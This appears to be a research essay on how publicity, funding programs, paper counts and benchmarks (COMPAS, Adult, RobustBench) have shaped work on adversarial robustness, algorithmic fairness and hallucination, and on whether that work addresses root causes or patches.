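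Similarity to a grant's topic mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A targeted grant therefore mostly attracts people who were already close to the topic. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which might more than offset the extra cost.

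NIH staff told Myers that they used requests to fill gaps where they had no active grants, so the topics weren't chosen at random. If scientists had avoided those topics for reasons unrelated to distance, the estimate could overstate their reluctance to move.

Publicity also played a part. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in one of its requests. The outbreak influenced funders, but its effect was somewhat diluted because the same request covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

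### How fairness and security got their own conferences

Twenty-one months after ProPublica's story about COMPAS, the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (then called FAT*, and ACM FAccT since 2020) took place at New York University on February 23 and 24, 2018. The organizers expected more than 450 people for 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials, according to a press release on the conference's website. Funders included Google, Facebook Research and the MacArthur Foundation. Solon Barocas, the general chair, described a community committed to "practical responses to the legal, policy, and ethical challenges" of new computing.

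Publicity from ProPublica's story didn't create the FAT* community, although the dates make the story look like a cause. FAT* grew out of several workshops, and one of them, FAT/ML, first met in December 2014, about 17 months before the story. Outside pressure did matter to FAT/ML's organizers, who mentioned fears among policymakers, regulators and advocates in their 2018 call for papers for the fifth workshop. Publicity may well have helped a workshop become a conference by attracting sponsors and an audience.

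Security researchers waited longer for a dedicated conference. In May 2022, more than eight years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper, Papernot announced SaTML in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2022). The new conference would focus on "theoretical and practical understandings of vulnerabilities inherent to ML systems" and help unify the people studying them.

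SaTML, a conference of the engineering society IEEE, was planned before ChatGPT's release, although it first met in February 2023, in Raleigh, North Carolina, just as jailbreaks were spreading. Its call for papers set a submission deadline of September 1, 2022, and scheduled decisions for November 15, about two weeks before the release. The topics listed for the fourth meeting, in Munich in March 2026, are nearly the same as the original ones. If jailbreaks have changed what SaTML publishes, they have done so within existing categories such as "novel attacks."

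### Money for robustness and fairness

In February 2019, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, asked for something close to a search for root causes. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), its call for proposals, described an arms race in which improved attacks kept getting past new defenses, and criticized the defenses as reactive and lacking a comprehensive theory. The program would run for 48 months, and one of its aims was to identify "the primary factors underlying ML vulnerabilities." DARPA would not pay for work that dealt only with specific attacks.

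DARPA (2019) cited a publicized failure as part of its justification when it introduced the program. In that experiment, the kind of model a self-driving car uses classified an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA did not say that the experiment had prompted the program, and by then researchers had been publishing attacks and defenses for five years.

The timetable also favored people already in the field. Applicants had two weeks to send an abstract and about two months to send a full proposal, which is hardly enough time to take up a new subject. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described their project only as a "multimillion-dollar" effort.

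The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, started a program on fairness the same year, partly funded by Amazon. The first call (NSF, 2019) offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects of up to three years. The stated goal was trustworthy AI that people would readily accept. The two partners intended to spend about $10 million each over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). For the last round, NSF (2021) reduced project budgets from $750,000–$1.25 million to $600,000–$1 million. In 2022, it announced up to $9.5 million for 13 projects.

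NSF cited a 2017 forum and a 2018 workshop of experts as background to the first call for proposals, and did not cite any scandal. Amazon had its own reasons to care about fairness after the 2018 news about its recruiting tool, but the timing doesn't show whether that story had any influence. Amazon had no say in which proposals won, but AIwire (2019) reported that this did little to reassure critics who worried that large technology companies were gaining undue influence over what counts as fair AI.

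Money for language model safety came from governments, charities and AI companies. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million in technical safety grants, with jailbreaks among the topics. That July, the UK government's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI from acting against its developers' intentions. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, and OpenAI had joined the contributors. Both programs address more capable future systems at least as much as failures that have already happened, so jailbreaks and hallucinations were at most part of the motive.

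### What the organizers asked for and what they got

All five of the programs and conferences below invited theory, fixes and evaluation:

| Call | Theory or causes | Fixes | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAT*, 2018 | Formal definitions of fairness and bias | Techniques and designs that reduce bias | Measures of unfairness, audits |
| GARD, 2019 | Factors that make models vulnerable or robust | Defenses against broad classes of attack | A shared testbed with realistic scenarios |
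| NSF and Amazon, 2019 | Proofs that some fairness criteria conflict | Algorithms that adapt to differences between groups | Statistical tests for bias in working systems |
| SaTML, 2023 | Forensic analysis of models | Defenses | Verification of models' properties |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Learning theory, game theory, study of models' inner workings | Training methods, controls on what models can do | Benchmarks and other tests |

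This is some evidence against the view that publicity drives funders to pay only for patches. But a list of welcome topics doesn't show how much money or how many places on the program each topic got. FAT*, for instance, also welcomed papers on law and policy, and its program had only 17 papers in total.

GARD's results look different from its aims. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four products: Armory, a platform for testing defenses; a toolbox for defending and evaluating models; a set of images for studying physical attacks on object detectors; and a collection of simple "test dummy" defenses with training materials. DARPA (2021) announced a release of such tools while the program was still running. None of them explains why adversarial examples exist. The list probably understates the theoretical work, though, because a web page for outside users would naturally feature software over theorems.

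One of GARD's rules may also have made its tests too easy. According to DARPA's call, the program would use only published attacks, and funded teams could not invent new ones. This kept defense funding from paying for stronger attacks, but a new defense can do well against every published attack and still fail an adaptive evaluation. DARPA reduced the problem by including attacks published during the program's four years.

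The NSF's program has a similar gap between request and result. In its first call, the NSF encouraged research on how sampling, data selection and training objectives affect fairness, all candidate root causes. It also required every project to show "computational innovation" and have a leader with computer science expertise. Some plausible causes of unfairness in a score like COMPAS are in policing and poverty, and a project about those would have had trouble qualifying unless it also included a new algorithm.

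Among the 13 projects NSF announced in 2022, titles such as "Bias Reduction in Medical Information" and "Advancing Optimization for Threshold-Agnostic Fair AI Systems" suggest mitigation, while "Fair Representation Learning: Fundamental Trade-Offs and Algorithms" suggests some theory. One project deals with risk scores in juvenile justice. No title indicates a study of why a particular disparity arose, though titles are weak evidence of what a project does over three years.

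A few extra years of funding would probably not move many researchers from building patches to investigating root causes, which is slow and may lead nowhere. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a national sample of academic researchers hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not other researchers, more willing to take risks. Longer grants and larger grants both made speed less of a priority. These effects were small, however, and the survey recorded only what people said they would do.

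A more basic limitation of funding records is that some winners would have done the same work anyway. One could test for this by comparing proposals that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. If the losers published similar research with other money, the program rewarded a shift that was already under way.

### Is it cheaper to change topic in machine learning?

The NSF and Amazon's $20 million comes to less than $7 million a year. Myers puts the price of moving one scientist by one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year, so that money would move six or seven people that far. Redirecting researchers must cost less in machine learning, because someone who has been studying translation errors can start on hallucination with the same computer and programming tools, and often the same model. In the biomedical sciences, by contrast, Myers points out that single pieces of laboratory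 equipment routinely cost more than $100,000. Hallucination papers grew roughly 17-fold between 2022 and 2024, which would be hard to explain if every author had needed a large grant to get started.

But equipment is only one obstacle to changing research topics. Myers's estimate also reflects specialized knowledge and scientists' preferences about what to work on, which still matter when the data are free. Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty in nearly all the fields they examined, including many that don't require a laboratory. I expect machine learning researchers to move sooner and in greater numbers than biologists, but to have many of the same difficulties after they switch.

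Researchers may also choose some kinds of work because they cost less. Anyone with access to a chatbot can find a jailbreak, and building a filter to block it takes few extra resources. To test whether some feature of the training data causes the failure, a researcher may have to change the data and retrain the model, which for a large model costs far more than most university groups can afford. Outsiders often can't see the original data either. A scandal that brings in many new researchers could therefore produce mostly attacks and patches, even if the newcomers would rather look for causes.

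## How papers divide among attacks, fixes, benchmarks and explanations

Nobody seems to have sorted the research in any of the four areas into work on root causes and work on patches. Researchers have sorted papers in other ways, such as by whether they present attacks or defenses, and their labels tend to leave explanations out or merge them with fixes. The closest thing to a direct count covers 95 papers on fairness in software. More than half of those papers are about reducing bias, and about a fifth are about explaining it.

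### How far attacks outnumber defenses

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counts the attack and defense papers cited in 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which are long reviews that organize what researchers know about a topic. Most of these reviews come from leading security conferences. Zhang labeled the cited papers using their titles and the reviews' descriptions of them, and checked the abstracts when those weren't enough. There were 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper.

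Papers that mainly explain a failure probably appear in neither total. Zhang labeled benchmarks, datasets, surveys and anything else "not primarily offensive or protective" as "Other" and left them out of the analysis. A paper that explained why neural networks have adversarial examples but proposed no attack or defense would belong in that group. Zhang doesn't report the group's size, but it could be large, since *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogs 195 AI safety benchmarks.

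Each paper also got only one label, for its dominant contribution, which suits the way researchers write less and less. *The Nature of NLP* (2024), which used a trained model to classify the contributions in about 29,000 papers on language processing, found that the average paper now contributes in more ways than ever before. If an attack paper also contains a good explanation, the explanation isn't counted.

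The ratio of 1.24 depends heavily on which reviews are used as the starting point. Zhang's appendix lists the counts for each review, and with duplicates left in, they add up to 787 attacks and 563 defenses, or 1.4 to 1. One review, of attacks by outsiders who can't see inside the model, contributes 172 of those attacks and only 5 defenses. Without it, the ratio is 1.1 to 1. Another review, of defenses that come with a mathematical guarantee, contributes 162 defenses and 19 attacks. Removing only that review makes the ratio 1.9 to 1.

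People who write reviews may also prefer to cite attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of transaction security unrelated to machine learning, reports the shares of defense and attack papers before and after selection. Of all 163 relevant papers, 43% were mainly about defense and 34% about attacks. Of the 41 selected for close study, 32% were about defense and 46% about attacks. The review attributes the reversal to the greater novelty and impact of papers that demonstrate a new threat. If papers were chosen the same way for Zhang's 16 reviews, attacks could be the largest group in the citations even if they are not the largest in the field.

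Zhang also counted papers in 21 ordinary surveys, 15 of which gave a usable ratio. The average was 2.15 attacks per defense, but an average of ratios gives a lot of weight to surveys with very few defenses. Adding up the papers in the same 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defenses, or 1.7 to 1. The ratio varies widely even among the three surveys about jailbreaks. One has 53 attacks and 30 defenses, another has 25 and 31, and the third has 41 and 8.

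Taking every relevant paper from a fixed set of conferences would be better. In a talk, Apruzzese (2023) described such a sample of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning, out of the 1,549 papers that four top security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. That is few enough for two people to read in full and label by hand.

### Security and AI conferences differ

Among the papers Zhang labeled, those from security venues leaned more heavily toward attacks (189 attacks and 90 defenses) than those from AI venues (332 attacks and 297 defenses). Each of the four main security conferences had between about two and three and a half attacks per defense. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, all large general AI conferences, had slightly more defenses than attacks.

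Computer vision is the exception on the AI side, with 4.6 attack papers per defense paper at one leading conference and 10 and 17 at two others. The last two ratios are so high and round that they are probably based on only a handful of defense papers, and a different set of reviews could easily change them.

Attack and defense papers appeared in similar numbers until about 2015. Attack papers then became more common, and the gap was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang warns against reading much into this because new papers take years to show up in reviews. The same delay makes the sample of little use for studying jailbreaks, since most of that research is too recent.

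### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Zhang thinks the imbalance comes mostly from incentives. An attack paper only needs to show that one attack works on one system, perhaps under favorable conditions. A defense paper has to persuade reviewers that no attack of a certain kind will work, across many models and datasets, and that the protected model is still accurate and fast. Anyone can later refute the defense with one counterexample, but an attack still counts as a discovery even after someone has fixed the system it broke.

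New models also help attackers, because each release is another target for old techniques. Zhang cites research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example. Papers applying it to language models surged after OpenAI released its GPT models, and many used weak tests. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which collected 932 papers on attacks against language models from 2023 to mid-2026, likewise found that researchers often rediscover attacks with slight variations.

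Cost and secrecy may add to the difference. A university laboratory can extract a neural network with fairly accessible equipment by measuring the physical signals of the chip it runs on, but preventing this may require redesigning the chip. Companies build defenses but have little reason to publish them.

These reasons are plausible, but Zhang has no data on what researchers submitted or what reviewers rejected. If security researchers submit twice as many attack papers, a fair conference would accept about twice as many. The argument also fits the general AI conferences less well, because defenses slightly outnumber attacks there even though they are just as hard to validate. Reviewers at those conferences may care more about new methods that score well. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined the values in 100 machine learning papers and found that 87% appealed to performance and 63% to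 novelty, both of which a patch with a good benchmark result offers.

One reply to Zhang is that a young field needs to find its problems before it can solve them. If researchers don't know how systems fail, they will build defenses against the wrong threats. Some attack papers also show that a threat is weaker than people believed, which saves others from defending against it. Zhang accepts this argument for some subfields, but not for adversarial examples or membership inference, where researchers have already spent years mapping the attacks. Zhang adds that the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened from 2017 to 2022.

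The widening gap between the numbers of attack and defense papers does not by itself show that research priorities changed. If a field grows tenfold and keeps producing six attacks for every five defenses, the gap also grows tenfold. Zhang would need to show that the ratio of attacks to defenses rose.

A very new subfield offers a rough test of the reply that young fields concentrate on attacks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers robots that run on language models and similar systems. Among the studies directly about such robots, it counts 50 attacks and 36 defenses, which fits the reply much better than its overall totals of 58 attacks and 61 defenses. Those totals include work from neighboring subjects such as autonomous driving, which supplied 22 of the defenses but only 3 of the attacks.

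More defense papers wouldn't necessarily mean more understanding. Carlini (2021) told an audience, "I don't care if a defense is robust," and wanted to learn something new from it instead. On that view, a failed defense that reveals why a model breaks is more valuable than a robust one that doesn't, and we can't distinguish the two by counting attacks and defenses.

### Fairness papers seldom explain the bias they reduce

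Fairness research has no attackers in this sense, so reviewers usually sort fixes by where they intervene. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 papers that propose or use such fixes on data in tables, such as loan or court records. Fewer than 10 appeared each year up to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. Of the 341, 212 change how the model learns, 123 change the training data, and 56 adjust a trained model. Some papers do more than one.

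AI conferences and journals published 139 of the papers, and venues for data research published 59. NeurIPS published 38, while the fairness conference now called FAccT published only 13. FAccT is younger and much smaller, so its lower count isn't evidence that its community avoids fixes. Still, few of the people building fixes presented them to the lawyers and social scientists who attend FAccT and may know more about where a disparity comes from.

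Hort and colleagues looked only for fixes, so their survey can't show how many other papers explain bias. The 692 papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected can't show this either, because their groups don't separate explanations from fixes. By far the largest group, "General Fairness & Bias Mitigation", has 319 papers (46.1%) and combines definitions of fairness with methods for achieving it. The other groups are areas of application or technique, such as health and recommender systems. A study of why a hospital's model underestimates some patients' needs would be in the health group, along with a patch for that model.

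For *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) searched for papers on software and fairness, kept 95 out of 1,722, and recorded whether each one tried to find bias, mitigate it or explain its underlying causes and mechanisms. A paper could have several of these aims. Of the 95 papers, 75 tried to find bias, 56 to mitigate it and 21 to explain it. Nepomuceno and Petrillo concluded that the field has a gap in understanding root causes.

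The small overlap between papers that explain bias and papers that mitigate it is more worrying than the small number of explanations, since one good explanation could guide dozens of fixes. Nepomuceno and Petrillo's lists of the papers in each group show that 47 of the 56 mitigation papers also look for bias, but only 6 also explain it, compared with 15 of the other 39 papers. This is roughly what one would expect if explanations and fixes were growing separately. But the people building fixes may have relied on explanations in other people's papers, which these labels wouldn't show.

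The sample is also narrow. Every paper had to mention both software and fairness in its title, abstract or keywords, so the sample mostly reflects the work of software engineers, who have a professional interest in testing. Sociologists or statisticians who study the origins of a disparity are unlikely to describe their subject in those terms.

Even familiar labels mean different things in different reviews. Nepomuceno and Petrillo put 47% of their papers (45 of 95) under "post-processing", while Hort and colleagues put 16% there (56 of 341). Nepomuceno and Petrillo used the term for any work on a model after training, including tests that only look for bias, so their higher share doesn't necessarily mean that software engineers have come to favor late fixes.

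### Reviews of hallucination research count different things

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, reviewed research on language models that write plausible but wrong code, such as calls to functions that don't exist. They report that 58% of the contributions were new methods, 27% were empirical studies and 14% were benchmarks. The remaining 1% was a single survey.

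Those percentages can't be simple shares of the papers in the review. Gao and colleagues selected 60 papers, 36 of them about code, and one paper out of 60 is closer to 2%. They may have counted some papers more than once. Their selection rules also favored methods, because every paper except surveys had to involve at least one method for a coding task. The 27% for empirical studies probably includes research on causes, but it would also include studies that only measured how often models make each kind of mistake.

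*Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) covers the same subject but divides it very differently. It sorts 50 papers into benchmarks, mitigation and taxonomies. Half of the papers involve a benchmark, 44% mitigation and 24% a taxonomy, with some papers counted in two groups. So benchmarks make up either a seventh or half of the research, depending on the review. The review has no group for explanations, and a taxonomy is at best a start on an explanation, since it can list the kinds of error without identifying their causes.

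General surveys of hallucination tend to concentrate on fixes, according to *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026). The paper compares ten earlier surveys in a table, which lists nine as covering mitigation and five as covering causes. The table is a rough guide at best, because it doesn't match the paper's own descriptions of earlier work. The paper describes prevention, meaning better data or training, as a typical focus, but the table lists only three surveys as covering it. The abstract also names detection as a main focus, and the table lists no surveys as covering that.

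Some recent surveys give more attention to causes. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) offers a detailed taxonomy of causes and links it to the stages of building a model, and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) focuses on underlying mechanisms. Surveys organize existing explanations, so these suggest that there was by then enough causal research to organize, though they don't show whether anyone designing fixes was using it.

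### Companies publish little about the patches they use

Many researchers who could fix a widely used model work for the company that makes it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used a language model to sort the 1,178 into eight topics. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Their work on ethics and bias declined so much that Strauss and colleagues describe it as a subject for universities alone.

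Strauss and colleagues blame the decline on commercial pressure and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from future AI. They may be right, but a count of papers can't establish motives, and some of the decline could reflect changes in publishing. Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because it was holding back research for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues also observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, and a paper written in those terms could easily be counted under alignment.

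Companies still do some fairness research. In the general fairness papers that Shrestha and colleagues studied, Google had the largest share of authorship among the leading institutions, at 18.6%. Its share fell to 9.6% when they counted only first authors, who usually lead the work.

Research on hallucination divides differently from research on bias. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "hallucinations" and "factual error", and credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. Universities had 28 such papers and companies had 24, but universities published more than twice as many papers on generative AI overall. The subject therefore made up about 1.6% of companies' generative AI papers and about 0.8% of universities'. Both figures are low, as Strauss and colleagues say, but companies' share may be higher partly because invented facts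 embarrass the company selling the product.

The database contains only four papers on moderation and filtering, although filters that block harmful requests or answers are a standard way to protect chatbots. Such filters are clearly patches. If companies rely on them but seldom write about them, any count of papers will understate the share of patches in the response to jailbreaks.

### Five papers that careful readers could classify differently

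Counting root causes and patches directly would require a reader to decide which is which, and some of the best-known papers show how hard that is. To defend against adversarial examples, Madry and colleagues changed what a network learns from. Ordinary training looks for settings θ that make the average error *L* on images *x* with correct labels *y* as small as possible. Their method, adversarial training, first finds the small change δ that does the most damage to each image and then trains on the result:

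min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here ε is the largest change allowed. According to a table in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the resulting model still classified 47% of small photographs correctly when other researchers attacked it. Most of the other defenses in the table fell to 15% or less.

Those attacks come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). An attacker normally uses the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. The paper found that several defenses had only made the gradient useless, so standard attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. It would be an attack paper under Zhang's rules.

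In fairness research, Kamiran and Calders proposed a method called "massaging". As Hort and colleagues describe it, the method ranks the training examples and changes the labels of borderline cases. In a record of past loan decisions, for example, it would change some refusals in the disadvantaged group to approvals and some approvals in the other group to refusals.

The remaining two papers concern hallucination. Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents relevant to a question and gives the model both the question and the documents. Dziri and colleagues asked whether chatbots learn to hallucinate from their training data or hallucinate on their own. They found that more than 60% of the responses in standard training conversations contained hallucinations. Gao and colleagues report that models trained on these conversations learned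 and amplified the errors.

| Work | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Root cause: ordinary training ignores altered images, and this corrects the objective | Patch: it protects only against changes of the kind and size used in training |
| Obfuscated gradients | Explanation: it shows why weak defenses looked strong | Attack: it leaves open why networks have adversarial examples |
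| Massaging | Root cause: past decisions were biased, and this corrects the record | Patch: it evens out the numbers without finding out which decisions were biased |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Root cause: the model lacked the facts, and this supplies them | Patch: the model still guesses when the documents don't contain the answer |
| Dziri and colleagues | Root cause: the errors were in the data | Partial cause: the models added errors of their own |

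Readers who agree on what these researchers did could still disagree about whether a method addresses a root cause or is a patch. Adversarial training addresses the cause if the failures in question come from small changes to pixels, though with 47% accuracy it is far from eliminating them. It is a patch if the failures include every alteration that fools a network but not a person. For retrieval, the disagreement would be about what causes the failure. A reader who thinks models hallucinate because they lack information will consider retrieval a cure. Gao and colleagues mention another cause that retrieval does not address, which is that many tests reward a model for giving an answer instead of responding "I don't know".

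Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Someone could train a chatbot on conversations with the hallucinations removed and count how many it still produces. Massaging is harder to test, because nobody has a record of the decisions an unbiased lender would have made.

Lamba and colleagues use coding rules close to those a direct count would need. A paper is about causes if it explains what produces hallucinations, about mitigation if its method repairs an answer after the model produces it, and about prevention if its method changes the data or training. They applied these rules to 30 papers but don't report how many received each label. The rules also classify fixes by when they intervene, and an early intervention can still be a patch. By analogy, massaging, which changes labels in the training data, would count as prevention whether or not those labels were wrong.

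To produce a usable count, researchers would have to define the class of failures before reading any papers, allow "cause unknown" as an answer, and report how often two independent readers agreed. They would also have to date the count, because later papers can change how earlier ones are classified. A reader in early 2018 might reasonably have accepted several defenses as cures for adversarial examples, then had to relabel them within weeks when *Obfuscated Gradients* appeared.

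## How benchmarks steer research

In April 2026, nearly ten years after ProPublica's story about COMPAS, researchers were still testing bias mitigation methods on the data behind the story. Others had been documenting serious faults in that data since 2019. Once a dataset becomes a benchmark, researchers need it to compare their results with earlier ones, which can keep a field working on one version of a failure. Benchmarks have also exposed exaggerated claims, particularly about defenses against adversarial examples. It is hard to say how much benchmarks redirected research in either case.

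### How an incident becomes a score

COMPAS became a benchmark after ProPublica's reporters matched its scores to court and jail records and released a file on 7,214 people. The file includes each person's race, criminal record, and whether they faced a new charge within two years. Anyone with a laptop could now work on a dispute about a company's product as a prediction problem.

Researchers then needed a score. One popular choice is the *equalized odds difference*, which is commonly defined as the larger of two gaps between groups A and B:

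max( |FPR_A − FPR_B| , |TPR_A − TPR_B| )

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who were labeled higher risk among those who did not reoffend, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share among those who did. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rates were 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, a gap of 21.4 points. The true positive rates were 72.0% and 52.3%, a gap of 19.7 points. COMPAS scores 21.4, the larger of the two gaps, and a model with equal rates for both groups would score 0.

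After that, researchers could compete to reduce the difference, and a new method looks good if it does so more than earlier methods without losing much accuracy. One standard method sets a different cutoff for each group. This can even out the error rates, but it is a patch because it doesn't fix what made them differ. A researcher who explained the cause of the 21.4-point difference without reducing it would have nothing to enter in the results table.

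Each new paper also gives later researchers a reason to use the same data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges other researchers' criticisms of the COMPAS data, including that it lacks a reliable record of who reoffended, but still reports results on it as "a technical comparison" with the earlier method it improves on. That decision is sensible for one paper, but when hundreds of authors make it, the field keeps using a benchmark that many of them distrust.

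### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, examined 558 fairness papers from 2014 to June 2021. They found 226 datasets, over 100 of which appeared in only one paper. Three datasets were the most popular, and the same three lead the counts in the 95 papers on software fairness that Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed:

| Dataset | What researchers predict | Uses in 558 fairness papers | Uses in 95 software fairness papers |
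|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether an American earned over $50,000, from a 1994 survey | 118 | 48 |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant was arrested again | 81 | 30 |
| German Credit | Whether a borrower repaid a bank loan made in 1973–1975 | 35 | 37 |

Only COMPAS came from a publicized failure. Two computer scientists prepared Adult in 1996 as a general test for machine learning. According to *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), its first use in fairness research was probably in a 2009 paper, which chose it partly because it recorded sensitive traits such as sex and race. Software packages for fairness research later included it as a standard example. So a dataset can become a benchmark without a scandal, but publicity may have sped up the adoption of COMPAS, whose data reached 81 uses in about five years.

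All three datasets have faults that affect what a good score means. In Adult, the problem is the $50,000 income cutoff, which in 1994 was at the 76th percentile for Americans overall but at the 88th for Black Americans and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most people in those two groups just by always predicting a low income. Ding and colleagues trained a standard model that was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. Higher accuracy for these groups is unusual, because models often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

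Ding and colleagues traced Adult back to the original survey, which records actual incomes, and moved the cutoff between $6,000 and $70,000. The measured unfairness and the measured loss of accuracy from reducing it both changed substantially. Giving each group the same share of positive predictions reduced accuracy much more with a cutoff near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A method that loses little accuracy on Adult could therefore lose much more elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to the method.

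In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted when each person received a score and found a processing error in the COMPAS data. ProPublica collected records up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had been scored by about April 1, 2014. Of the people scored later, it dropped those who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. This raised the rate of repeat offenses in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

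ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, whom the error did not affect, and the false negative rate barely changed. But a model trained on the faulty file learns a base rate about nine points too high, and anyone who uses the file to study how often high scores are right will get the wrong answer.

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, raise a broader problem that correcting the file can't fix. The data record arrests, and police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same behavior. A method can therefore equalize error rates in predicting arrests and still treat people who did the same things unequally. Even a fair score may not lead to fair decisions, because judges can ignore it or apply it selectively.

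Bao and colleagues also show how the choice of what to predict can hide a root cause. Some courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, often called flight risk. In surveys, defendants mention work, transportation and scheduling problems. Free childcare at court and text message reminders would address those causes, but a benchmark that records only whether someone appeared gives researchers no reason to consider them.

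Researchers often use the German Credit dataset to test whether a model treats men and women equally, but Fabris and colleagues point out that the data don't reliably show anyone's sex, because one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married. A corrected version with accurate documentation came out in 2019, but researchers were still extracting borrowers' sex from the old one years later.

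### Have fairness researchers changed datasets?

Ding and colleagues offered a replacement for Adult, with five prediction tasks based on recent census surveys and separate data for each state and year. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses three of these tasks but also keeps Adult, COMPAS and the corrected German data because they are arguably the field's "*de facto* benchmark".

The old datasets remain common elsewhere. Adult appeared in 33 of the 48 works that *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) covers. (In federated learning, several institutions or devices train a model together without pooling their data.) *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (April 2026) tests methods on COMPAS, Adult and a credit dataset, and calls all three "well-established benchmarks". None of these counts is broken down by year, so use of the old datasets may be falling slowly. Better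 data alone might not help much, since *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that researchers often leave out minority groups and don't document how they prepared their data.

The choice of dataset can change which method performs best. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven bias mitigation methods on 44 datasets. They treated each combination of a dataset and a sensitive trait, such as age, as one of 136 scenarios. They included an unmodified model for comparison and ran everything five times, training 5,440 models in total. No method was consistently best, and the rankings varied considerably between scenarios. In many cases a method changed a score by no more than 0.01. A method that performs best on Adult and COMPAS may therefore do so only because it suits those two datasets.

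### What RobustBench measures

Adversarial examples have a more carefully designed benchmark. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand small changes to their input. Its busiest track uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each color value in an image can range from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change any of them by up to 8. The quantity of interest is robust accuracy:

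(1/*n*) × the number of images *x* for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here *n* is the number of test images, *f* is the classifier, *y* is the correct label and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one value. Nobody can try every possible change to an image, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four automatic attacks. If all four fail on an image, RobustBench counts the model as correct on it, although a better attack might have worked. The published figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one.

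Scores on this track rose between 2019 and 2024. RobustBench gives 59.53% for one strong 2019 model, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 65.87% for a 2020 model and 66.10% for a 2021 model. A 2024 model led the RobustBench ranking in spring 2026 with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Even this model fails on more than a quarter of the images when someone alters them in ways a person would hardly notice.

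The standstill since 2024 could mean that the methods have reached a limit or that researchers have moved on. The 98 models on the track that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed all date from 2018 to 2024. This suggests that few researchers were still submitting models, although some may have withheld models that fell short.

Some work continues outside the leaderboard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a model that adds randomness to its answers and isn't trained on adversarial examples. This result isn't comparable with the 73.71% because the attack has to average over 20 random runs. The best earlier result the paper gives for randomized defenses under the same kind of test is 71.29%.

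The leading entry still relies on adversarial training, using 300 million synthetic images. Its success shows that a known method improves with more data, but not why ordinary training leaves networks so fragile. Researchers may have scaled up that method because the leaderboard made each added point of robust accuracy visible, or because so little else worked.

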